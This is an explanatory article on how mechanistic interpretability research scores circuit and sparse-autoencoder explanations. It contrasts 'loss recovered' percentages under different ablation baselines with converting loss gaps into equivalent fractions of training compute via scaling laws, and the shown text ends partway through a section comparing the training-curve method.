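# Measuring unexplained circuit loss in training compute or model size

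## Circuit explanations, loss and scaling laws

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs, often by proposing explanations of parts of the network. A common way to test an explanation is to replace the part with it and measure how much worse the network then predicts text. Papers usually report the result as a percentage of "loss recovered". A few also report the fraction of the original training compute that would have produced an equally weak network, and a related proposal is to report the size of an ordinary model that predicts as badly. Because of how loss falls during training, an explanation can look nearly complete as a percentage of loss recovered but poor as a fraction of compute.

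### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are its numerical weights, so that the actual next token gets a high probability. Cross-entropy loss measures how well the model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all positions. The loss is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions.

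Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.05 to the correct tokens at three positions. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 3.00, and their average, the loss, is 1.69 nats. More than half of the total comes from the third token, which the model predicted badly. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.18 would have about the same loss.

In practice, loss ranges from about 2 nats for good models to more than 10 for useless ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trained model with 67 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. A model that spread probability evenly over that vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats (own calculation). The trained model's loss is 2.71 nats, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about one in fifteen.

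### Circuit hypotheses and replacement models

A circuit hypothesis is a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part computes. The standard example is induction. If token B followed token A earlier in a text, many models predict B when A appears again. The usual hypothesis is that two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions, produce this behaviour. One head records at each position which token came before it, and a head in a later layer uses those records to find the token that followed A last time.

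*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this kind of reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and validating the descriptions. Researchers use replacement models for validation. A replacement model is the original network with some of its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on a given text) or weights overwritten with values derived from the explanation. Researchers run both models on the same text, and the loss gap is the replacement model's loss minus the original's.

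A large gap is evidence against the explanation, which has either missed mechanisms or included spurious ones. A small gap is weaker evidence in its favor. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. For example, a lookup table of the network's output for every input would leave no gap without explaining how the network computes those outputs.

Much of the work on this subject builds its replacement models in one of three ways.

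**Causal scrubbing** is an algorithm for testing interpretability hypotheses, described in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A hypothesis about what information a component carries implies that some inputs are interchangeable for that component. For example, if a head detects only whether the current token has appeared before, its activation on one text should work just as well on any other text where the answer is the same. The algorithm works back from the output to the input, replacing each component's activation with one from a randomly chosen input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis gives a component no role, the replacement can come from any input. The hypothesis passes if these replacements leave the loss unchanged.

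Replacing a component's activation with one from another input is one form of ablation, which means removing the component's contribution. Researchers also ablate by setting the activation to zero or to its mean. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues against these two methods, partly because they can put the network into states that never occur in normal use. This may make the network perform worse or better for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Both methods also erase variation that later components may rely on.

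**Sparse autoencoders** rewrite the activations at one place in the network. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of coefficients, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each coefficient by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

x ≈ x₀ + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

The directions d form a dictionary with many more entries than x has dimensions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used about 131,000 entries for a single layer of Google's Gemma-7B in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Each entry is a feature, and researchers hope that a person can say what it stands for. Training usually rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead kept only the k largest coefficients in *Scaling and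 evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and used this method to train an autoencoder with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. They built the replacement model by feeding the reconstruction to the rest of the network in place of x.

An autoencoder of this kind describes what the network represents at one point, but not how the network computed it. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts the layer's output from a few features, so it can replace the layer's computation. Researchers mostly apply transcoders to the MLP layers, which process each position separately. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their small model with transcoders at once.

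**Parameter decomposition** splits a network's weights into parts. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), the parts add up to the original weights, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. The 2026 method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple (rank-one) matrices plus a small remainder. A second network, trained alongside, estimates how much each part matters at each position in the text. The training goal is to keep the output roughly unchanged when any combination of unimportant parts is partly or completely removed, including combinations an optimiser picks to do the most damage.

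For the 67-million-parameter model, this decomposition gave about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 are needed at each position. The loss was 2.72 with all the parts switched on and only the small remainder left out, compared with 2.71 for the original model. It was 3.02 with only the parts of estimated importance above 0.5 switched on. Both losses come from the same decomposition, so a reported loss means little without the rule for what the researchers switched off.

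### Loss recovered

A loss gap of 0.3 nats is hard to judge on its own. The usual remedy is to compare it with the loss of a network in which the part under study does nothing useful, called the baseline loss:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − replacement loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.0 nats, which rises to 7.0 when researchers ablate the part being explained, and their replacement model has a loss of 2.5. The explanation then recovers (7.0 − 2.5) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.9, or 90 percent, and the loss gap is 0.5 nats. A higher loss after ablation would raise the percentage without any change to the explanation.

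The score can be below 0 or above 100 percent. In the same example, a replacement loss of 7.5 gives −10 percent and a loss of 1.9 gives 102 percent. A score above 100 percent can occur if the replacement removes something that was hurting predictions on that text. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* uses this measure to help compare losses but says it is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

### Scaling laws

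Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's loss from the resources spent on training it. The form given in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), written for compute, is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), and A and a are positive constants. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is not perfectly predictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, the only part that shrinks with more training.

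A second version separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This A differs from the A in the compute formula. The term A/N^α is the loss added by limited model size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND. If a developer divides each compute budget between N and D to minimize loss, both terms fall as the same power of C, and the two-variable law reduces to the compute law with a = αβ/(α + β).

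The best-known constants come from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the two-variable law to their final losses. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 usable data points from one of the DeepMind paper's figures, reading the losses off the colours of the dots. The published constants fitted these points badly. One cause was rounding, since printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 shifts the data term by about 13 percent at typical dataset sizes. The other was that the optimiser used in the original fit had stopped too early, which the DeepMind team later confirmed. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted the same recovered data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) and got almost exactly the 2024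 values.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Compute exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.155 (own calculation) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.178 (own calculation) |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 1.8172 | 477.82 | 0.3473 | 2143.62 | 0.3672 | 0.178 |

For Chinchilla, the model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens that DeepMind built on its findings, the 2022 constants predict a loss of 1.92 and the 2024 constants predict 1.97. These predictions are close, but the reducible part of the loss, which more training could remove, is more than 40% larger under the 2022 constants (0.23) than under the 2024 ones (0.16) (own calculations). The 2024 fit is the better of the two, but its standard error on E is 0.03, about a fifth of Chinchilla's reducible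 loss.

E is always an extrapolation. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte (a unit that does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens), while the best released model used as a reference had reached 0.638. E also depends on the kind of text. Fits of the same formula in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) give 1.857 for Wikipedia and 1.367 for Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text. The constants in the table are therefore unreliable for a model trained on different text.

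The fitted exponent depends on E. One set of training runs in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives a compute exponent of 0.044 when E is fixed at zero and 0.065 when E is also fitted, with a value near 0.99. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving E out can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. They also doubt the two-variable formula, because a small neural network fitted to the DeepMind data predicted held-out losses with roughly half the formula's squared error. The network gave a compute exponent of 0.16 instead of 0.178.

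The formula is also less reliable when extrapolated to larger models. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, found that it describes the DeepMind runs well when fitted to all of them, but does worse when fitted to the runs that used less compute and tested on runs that used up to 50 times as much as the largest run in the fit. This is less of a problem here than for developers planning a bigger model, because a replacement model normally predicts worse than the original and so corresponds to less compute, often within the range of existing training runs. Staying within that range does less to reduce the uncertainty about E.

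### Why equal drops in loss cost ever more compute

Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor removes a fixed fraction of the reducible loss, which amounts to fewer nats as that loss shrinks. With the 2024 constants and the best split between parameters and data, the compute law becomes L(C) ≈ 1.817 + 2,710·C^(−0.1783), which gives the following compute requirements (own calculations).

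| Loss (nats) | Reducible loss | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.217 | 0.4 | 3.1 × 10^21 | – |
| 2.117 | 0.3 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 |
| 2.017 | 0.2 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 10 |
| 1.917 | 0.1 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 49 |

Each row's loss is 0.1 nats lower than that of the row above it. The first step takes five times the compute, and the last takes 49 times. Halving the reducible loss from any starting point also takes 49 times the compute. This factor is sensitive to the exponent. It would be 76 with an exponent of 0.16 and 88 with the 2022 fit's exponent of 0.155.

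The same pattern holds without a floor, as in an earlier law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) calculates that under this law, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as many parameters. A floor makes further reductions even harder, because the number of parameters needed for each one grows without limit as the loss approaches E.

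The loss-recovered formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every nat between the baseline and the original model equally. In the example above, the 4.5 nats that the explanation recovers include reductions that a model achieves early in training with little compute. The missing 0.5 nats are the ones closest to the original model's loss, where a given amount of compute reduces loss the least. Converting the loss gap into training compute reflects this difference.

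## How the baseline sets the percentage of loss recovered

A participant in a forum discussion of sparse autoencoders gave an example of how the percentage can mislead. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Setting the activations at one layer to zero raises the loss to 13, and replacing them with an autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 3. The autoencoder recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91 percent, of the loss. But it still raises the model's loss by 1 nat, which is equivalent to the typical probability of the correct token falling from 13.5 to 5 percent (own calculation).

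These numbers are realistic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report a loss of 2.93 for one autoencoder on Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 1.97 for the original model and 11.68 after zero ablation. That autoencoder recovers 90.2 percent of the loss, although most of their others at the same layer recover more.

In the forum example, a baseline of 7 nats would give 80 percent and a baseline of 4 nats would give 50 percent (own calculations). The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) ("SAE" is short for sparse autoencoder) in effect uses the second baseline, because its score reaches zero when the loss is double the original. The post warns against comparing its numbers with those in other papers.

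### What each baseline represents

Each baseline is the loss of a predictor that lacks some information. The choices differ in how much the predictor still knows.

| Baseline | What the researchers do | What the predictor still has |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set the activation to zero | The rest of the network, but not even the activation's usual value |
| Mean ablation | Set the activation to its average over a dataset | The usual value, but nothing about the current input |
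| Resampling | Insert the activation from a random other input | A realistic activation that describes the wrong input |
| Optimal ablation | Insert the constant that gives the lowest loss | The most useful value that carries no information about the input |
| Shuffled labels | Compare the model's outputs with the answers to other inputs | The model's confidence and its usual mix of answers |
| Unigram or bigram statistics | Predict from the frequencies of tokens or of pairs of tokens | Token counts, but no network |

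Zero ablation can make a network confidently wrong, so that it predicts much worse than uniform guessing. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of 12.5 nats. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured a loss of 30.4 nats after zeroing the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, at layer 13. With zero ablation as the baseline, uniform guessing would already recover 64 percent of the loss (own calculations).

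The same researchers consider mean ablation better justified. An autoencoder with no active features still outputs its constant term, x₀, which can be close to the mean activation. With a mean-ablation baseline its score would correctly tend towards zero, but with zero ablation the constant raises the score. In their most extreme result, an autoencoder on the attention output of Gemma's layer 27 scored 121 percent, even though its average number of active features rounds to 0.0. Replacing the activation at that site with its mean lowers the loss, which they attribute to a mismatch between their text and Gemma's training data. Mean ablation would not fix the score there, because the baseline loss would be lower than the original loss.

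Conmy, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a forum comment that zero ablation is not a great baseline. The team kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work, and also because a mean-ablation baseline requires choosing which data to average over.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that the usual ablations combine two kinds of damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the input. What they call spoofing distorts the computation in later parts of the network, because the inserted value either suggests a different input or produces a combination of activations that never arose in training. They look for the constant that gives the lowest average loss. No method that ignores the input can do better, because it must insert either one constant or values chosen at random, and random values cannot have a lower average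 loss than the best single value.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was 11 percent of the gap under zero ablation, 18 percent of the gap under resampling and 33 percent of the gap under mean ablation. Most of the gap measured by the older methods therefore came from spoofing. At the 11 percent ratio, a replacement model that recovers 95 percent of the loss against zero ablation would recover only 55 percent against optimal ablation (own calculation). This estimate is rough because Li and Janson measured the distance from the original model's predictions instead of the loss on correct tokens.

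### Scores for the same autoencoders under two baselines

Few papers report scores under more than one baseline. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask report them for ten autoencoders on the residual streams of two small models. Four of the ten are shown here.

| Model | Features in dictionary | Recovered, zero ablation | Recovered, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
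| GPT-2 small | 12,288 | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-2 small | 98,304 | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-410M | 16,384 | 98.3% | 97.9% |

Switching to mean ablation lowers the scores slightly without changing the general impression. The share of loss still missing grows by 40 to 50 percent for the GPT-2 autoencoders and by a little over 20 percent for the Pythia ones (own calculations). Mean ablation still compares the autoencoder with a network that has lost all information about the input at that layer.

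The choice of site matters much more. The following results from Rajamanoharan and colleagues are for four autoencoders on Gemma-7B, whose original loss is 2.543. The last column shows their scores recalculated with a uniform guess over the vocabulary as the baseline.

| Site | Loss after zero ablation | Loss gap with autoencoder | Recovered, zero ablation | Recovered, uniform guess (own calculation) |
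|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 13 | 30.36 | 0.472 | 98.3% | 95.2% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 26.11 | 1.381 | 94.1% | 86.1% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 2.588 | 0.011 | 76.4% | 99.9% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 2.557 | 0.008 | 46.1% | 99.9% |

Under zero ablation, the residual-stream autoencoder has the highest score and the attention autoencoder has the lowest, 46 percent, although the residual-stream autoencoder's loss gap is about 60 times as large. Removing one attention layer's output hardly affects Gemma, so even a tiny gap is a large share of the possible damage. Scoring the autoencoders against the same baseline reverses the order, but this doesn't make the attention autoencoder a better explanation. It then scores 99.9 percent mainly because the rest of the network is intact, and removing the layer's output altogether would score almost as well. The zero-ablation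 score better shows how much of that layer's contribution the autoencoder preserves.

### A hypothesis that does worse than guessing

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to study a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model is almost perfect on randomly generated strings, with a loss of 0.0003. The researchers hypothesised that three attention heads determine its answer. Two check whether the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the third checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones when the string is read from the right.

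*Causal scrubbing* uses the model's loss with shuffled labels, 4.30, as its baseline. The stated reason is that the goal was to explain why the model makes its guesses, and someone with no idea why could only propose that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. This baseline is higher than the loss of a sensible guess because the model stays confident while its outputs no longer match the labels. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a predictor that always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of 0.573.

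| Predictor | Loss | Recovered, shuffled labels | Recovered, constant guess (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| First hypothesis, with an added check of the first parenthesis | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| First hypothesis | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% (own calculation) | 0% |
| Most detailed hypothesis | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The most detailed hypothesis also specified how the heads get the information they use. On the researchers' scale, it recovered 72 percent of the loss, but a constant guess recovers 87 percent.

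One of the researchers acknowledged this in a later comment but still considered the explanation meaningful. The original model is very confident, and scrubbing preserves the variation in its activations, so the scrubbed model is often confident too and incurs a high loss when it is wrong. The researcher expected a simple linear adjustment of the scrubbed model's output, fitted to minimise the loss, to do much better than a constant guess, but reported no test of this. Another objection in the thread was that nobody else should be expected to care about results worse than a constant guess without extensive justification.

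The accuracy figures support the researcher. The scrubbed model classifies 82 percent of strings correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 percent of the time, so the hypothesis has captured something about how the model works. The 72 percent of loss recovered is not evidence of this, because a predictor that ignores its input gets a higher score.

### What token counts can recover

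An n-gram table predicts the next token using only counts of how often each token followed the previous few in a large body of text. The forum post *Dmitry’s Koan* uses such tables to argue that any interpretation of a network is made at some level of precision. By its account, counts of sequences of up to three or four tokens explain almost all of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Yet the table predicts worse than GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, or even a much smaller transformer.

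The post gives no losses, and elsewhere it calls the share "the majority", which is a weaker claim. If the untrained model had a loss of 10.8 nats and the trained one a loss of 2.0, a table would have to reach a loss of 6.4 to recover half of the difference and 2.9 to recover 90 percent (own calculation). The weaker claim is enough for the argument. A large part of the drop from an untrained model's loss comes from regularities that a counting program can also find, so an explanation can recover that part without describing anything specific to a large model.

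Using the loss of a unigram or bigram table as the baseline removes the credit for these regularities. The resulting percentages are still hard to interpret. One forum commenter estimated that even a score of 98 percent on such a scale would leave a gap like the one between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

### Comparing methods on one model

None of this matters much for the purpose that most papers have, which is to compare two methods at the same place in the same model. Write O for the original loss, b for one baseline and b′ for another. If a replacement model has a score of s under the first baseline, its score s′ under the second follows from

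1 − s′ = (1 − s) · (b − O) / (b′ − O)

The last factor is the same for every replacement model. As long as both baselines are above the original loss, switching between them multiplies every missing share by the same positive number, so the order doesn't change. Rajamanoharan and colleagues defend their results by pointing out that with mean ablation or raw losses, their graphs would look identical except for the labels on the vertical axis. *Causal scrubbing* likewise describes the percentage as an "arithmetic aid" for comparing losses.

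The ratio between two autoencoders' shares of unrecovered loss doesn't depend on the baseline either. On GPT-2 small, the autoencoder with 768 features leaves about four times as much loss unrecovered as the one with 98,304, whether Bussmann and Leask use zero or mean ablation as the baseline (own calculation). An improvement from 98 to 99 percent of loss recovered halves the remaining gap, which is easy to miss on a graph that runs from 0 to 100.

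The defence does not apply to circuits, because researchers keep a few components and ablate all the others, so the ablation method affects the replacement model's loss as well as the baseline. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports tests of a known GPT-2 circuit for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. The score was the share of the model's preference for the correct name that the circuit preserved. It was lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and it changed when the researchers ablated connections between components instead of whole components. It also rose with the number of texts used to compute the mean.

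The choice of ablation method can even change how good a circuit appears. Li and Janson compared the circuit earlier researchers had found by hand for this task with circuits found by an algorithm. Under the older ablation methods, the algorithm found smaller circuits with gaps 84 to 85 percent lower than the manual circuit's, which suggests that the manual circuit is poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29 percent lower.

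### Using a better model as the baseline

Another forum participant guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90 percent of GPT-4's loss under zero ablation. Researchers could instead make GPT-2 itself the zero point. An explanation of GPT-4 would then need to beat GPT-2 to get a positive score, a much harder test than beating a network with a missing layer. The two models split text into tokens differently, so researchers would first have to convert their losses to a common unit, such as bits per byte.

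By the formula above, however, using a weaker model as the baseline only moves the zero point and stretches the scale. Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.917 and the baseline has a loss of 2.217, the two ends of the earlier table of compute requirements. A replacement model with 67 percent recovered would have two thirds of the improvement in nats, but the last third would still take 49 times the compute. A baseline closer to the original model makes the percentage more sensitive, but with any baseline the percentage is linear in loss, while the compute required follows a power law.

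### Reporting in 2026

Loss recovered against zero ablation was still in use in late 2026. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used it to measure reconstruction in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of how much data autoencoders need. They followed the default settings of SAEBench, which they call the standard benchmark for evaluating sparse autoencoders, so other papers that use those defaults report the same kind of number.

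The researchers trained autoencoders on activations from 5 million to 500 million tokens and concluded that the smaller amounts are often nearly sufficient for reconstruction. In one comparison on the model Gemma-2-2B, the score was 0.993 with 5 million randomly chosen tokens and 0.995 with 500 million. The missing shares are 0.7 and 0.5 percent, so the loss gap was roughly 40 percent larger with less data, although rounding allows anything from about 20 to 70 percent (own calculation). When the researchers instead chose the 5 million tokens to make the activations as varied as possible, the score was 0.985. That is only one percentage point below the score of the full-data autoencoder, but the loss gap is about three times as large. The ranking is sound because the model and site are the same throughout.

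## Converting a loss gap into a fraction of training compute

The compute equivalent of a replacement model is the fraction of the original model's training compute that would produce a model with the same loss as the replacement. If it is 10 percent, the replacement predicts text no better than a model trained with a tenth of the original's compute. The measure requires no baseline loss, but it requires knowing how loss falls as compute grows.

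### Origins of the proposal

Ryan Greenblatt suggested a version of this conversion in August 2023, in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's forum post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). With "very ambitious success" in mechanistic interpretability, researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and account for 90 percent of the "bits of optimization" that training had applied to it. Roughly speaking, they could then build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90 percent of its training compute. Greenblatt expected this to require explaining well above 99 percent of the loss. Greenblatt also estimated that research on curve-detecting neurons in an image model had explained about half of the loss, and probably well under 10 percent of the bits.

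The idea came up again that December in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue. Buck Shlegeris objected to measuring explanations against ablation, because GPT-2 small already closes most of the loss gap between a mean-ablated network and GPT-4. Neel Nanda asked about using the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-2 instead, and Shlegeris replied that this only rescales the percentage. Greenblatt suggested taking the absolute loss and finding its place on a curve of loss against training compute. He also proposed a project to measure the "training compute explained" by the best English explanations of randomly chosen autoencoder features.

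In April 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI made a similar suggestion in the comments on *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), the forum post announcing the Gemma and Pythia results discussed above. Gao called the "equivalent compute efficiency hit" a more natural measure. Arthur Conmy explained that this meant how much less compute a developer would need to train a different language model to the same loss as the original with the autoencoder inserted.

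Two months later, Gao and colleagues applied the measure to their GPT-4 autoencoder and reported 10 percent of training compute. The same autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss when measured against zero ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues adopted the measure in 2026 under the name "pretraining compute recovered", but calculated it differently.

### The conversion formula

The calculation starts from the compute law, L(C) = E + A·C^(−a). If C₀ is the original model's training compute, its reducible loss R is

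R = A·C₀^(−a)

A replacement model with a loss gap of d has a reducible loss of R + d. An ordinary model reaches that loss with some smaller amount of compute, C₁:

R + d = A·C₁^(−a)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes A:

1 + d/R = (C₁/C₀)^(−a)

The compute equivalent f is C₁/C₀, so

f = (1 + d/R)^(−1/a)

The formula uses only the loss gap, the original model's loss, E and the exponent. It doesn't require the original compute, which many developers keep secret.

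The 2022 DeepMind constants, as printed, are E = 1.69 and an exponent of about 0.154 (0.155 before rounding). The table below applies them to the forum example from the previous section, where the original model has a loss of 2.00 and zero ablation raises it to 13. The original model's reducible loss is 0.31 nats (own calculations).

| Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Compute equivalent |
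|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 0.035 | 99.7% | 50% |
| 0.13 | 98.8% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 97.3% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 95.5% | 0.2% |
| 1.0 | 90.9% | 0.009% |

The last row is the autoencoder from that example. By this formula, a model with about one ten-thousandth of the training compute would predict equally well. The power −1/a is about −6.5, so a moderate increase in reducible loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. For example, a 42 percent increase, from 0.31 to 0.44 nats, corresponds to a 90 percent cut. The first row agrees with Greenblatt's expectation, since a compute equivalent of 90 percent requires recovering 99.95 percent of the loss in this example.

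For gaps much smaller than R, the formula is close to a straight line:

f ≈ 1 − d/(a·R)

Here a·R is 0.048 nats, so each additional thousandth of a nat lowers the fraction of training compute by about two percentage points. Losses printed to two decimal places are therefore too coarse to distinguish 90 percent from 100 percent.

The same loss gap corresponds to a smaller fraction of training compute in a stronger model, because a stronger model has less reducible loss. With these constants, a gap of 0.13 nats corresponds to 46 percent of the original training compute for an original loss of 2.71, 10 percent for a loss of 2.00 and 5 percent for a loss of 1.92 (own calculations). Greenblatt made the related point in the dialogue that a given percentage of loss explained corresponds to a larger fraction of the model's compute in smaller models, because returns have diminished less.

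A compute equivalent can exceed 100 percent if the replacement predicts better than the original, but it can't be negative. The formula stops making sense for replacements that do worse than uniform guessing, as Gemma-7B does after zero ablation of the residual stream. Such a network is worse than an untrained model, but the formula still gives a tiny positive amount of compute, because a power law has no upper limit on loss.

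### Sensitivity to the constants

Researchers can try to estimate E, unlike the baseline loss, which they choose. But the estimates are uncertain, and for large gaps the result depends heavily on them. The next table repeats three of the cases above with other constants, again for an original loss of 2.00 (own calculations). The rows for E = 1.5 and E = 1.8 are hypothetical.

| Constants | Gap of 0.005 | Gap of 0.13 | Gap of 1.0 |
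|---|---|---|---|
| E = 1.5, a = 0.154 | 94% | 22% | 0.08% |
| E = 1.69, a = 0.154 (2022 fit) | 90% | 10% | 0.009% |
| E = 1.8, a = 0.154 | 85% | 4% | 0.0009% |
| E = 1.817, a = 0.178 (2024 fit) | 86% | 5% | 0.003% |

Raising E from 1.5 to 1.8 divides the last figure by 90. Changing E alone somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a higher E usually comes with a higher fitted exponent, which partly cancels the effect. The 2024 fit has a slightly higher E than the hypothetical 1.8 but gives a compute equivalent three times as large for the biggest gap. A gap of 1 nat still leaves less than a thousandth of the compute under all four sets of constants.

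The uncertainty matters less for small gaps, because the result then depends only on the product a·R, the slope of loss against the logarithm of compute at the original model. A developer can measure this slope without estimating E by training a few models with slightly less compute than the original.

The same approach works for larger gaps if the developer has trained models across a wide range of compute budgets. The developer can plot the models' final losses against compute and find the budget at which the curve reaches the replacement model's loss. E matters when researchers take constants from someone else's models, or when the replacement's loss falls outside the range of their own runs.

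### Using the original model's training curve

Bushnaq and colleagues compared losses directly, without using scaling laws. They measured the replacement model's loss on validation text, which is kept out of training, and looked for the point in the original model's training when it had the same validation loss. The compute equivalent is the compute used up to that point divided by the total. A result of 27 percent means that the replacement has the same validation loss as the original did 27 percent of the way through pretraining.

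Using the model's own training curve requires only a record of validation loss during training, or saved checkpoints on which to measure it. The two models being compared automatically have the same tokenizer, architecture and training data. But this method compares the replacement with a model partway through training, whereas the compute law describes models that have finished training, each the best size for its compute budget. The training curve therefore tends to give a higher fraction.

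One cause is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it as training goes on. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models similar to GPT-2, with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Their standard schedule lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of the run. When they kept the rate constant instead, the late drop in loss disappeared.

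Their explanation uses a simplified model in which the loss has two parts. One part comes from the parameters' distance from their best values and shrinks quickly at first. The other comes from random variation between batches of training text. The parameters are in effect an average over recent updates. A lower learning rate makes that average cover a longer period, so more of the random variation cancels out and the loss falls.

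A checkpoint from the middle of a run still contains much of this noise, so it predicts worse than a model trained to finish at that step, with the learning rate lowered in time. The original model therefore reaches the replacement's loss later than a finished run of the same size would have. With a constant learning rate this difference disappears, because every step is equivalent to the end of a shorter run.

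Model size is the other cause. A developer with a tenth of the compute would train a smaller model, while an early checkpoint has all the parameters of the original and has simply seen less text. In the two-variable scaling law, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, stopping early increases only the data term. If R_D is the original model's data term, the fraction for finished runs of the same size is

f = (1 + d/R_D)^(−1/β)

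With the 2022 constants, an original loss of 2.00 and the best split between parameters and data, R_D is 0.17 nats of the 0.31 nats of reducible loss. A gap of 0.005 nats still corresponds to 90 percent of the training compute, a gap of 0.13 to 13 percent instead of 10, and a gap of 1.0 to 0.1 percent instead of 0.009 (own calculations). Fixing the model size therefore barely changes the result for small gaps but changes it by more than a factor of ten for large ones.

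The learning rate has an additional effect. Suppose that checkpoints partway through the run have losses 0.05 nats higher than finished runs of the same length. A replacement with a gap of 0.13 nats then matches the checkpoint at 25 percent of the run, instead of 13 percent (own calculation). Small gaps may fall entirely within the final drop, when the original model's loss falls unusually fast. The training curve could then give a figure close to 100 percent even if a planned run would have needed noticeably less compute.

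### When the training curve gives a lower figure

The training curve sometimes gives a lower figure than the formula. For a gap of 0.13 nats in a model with a loss of 2.71, Bushnaq and colleagues got 27 percent from the training curve, while the formula with the 2022 constants gives 46 percent (own calculation).

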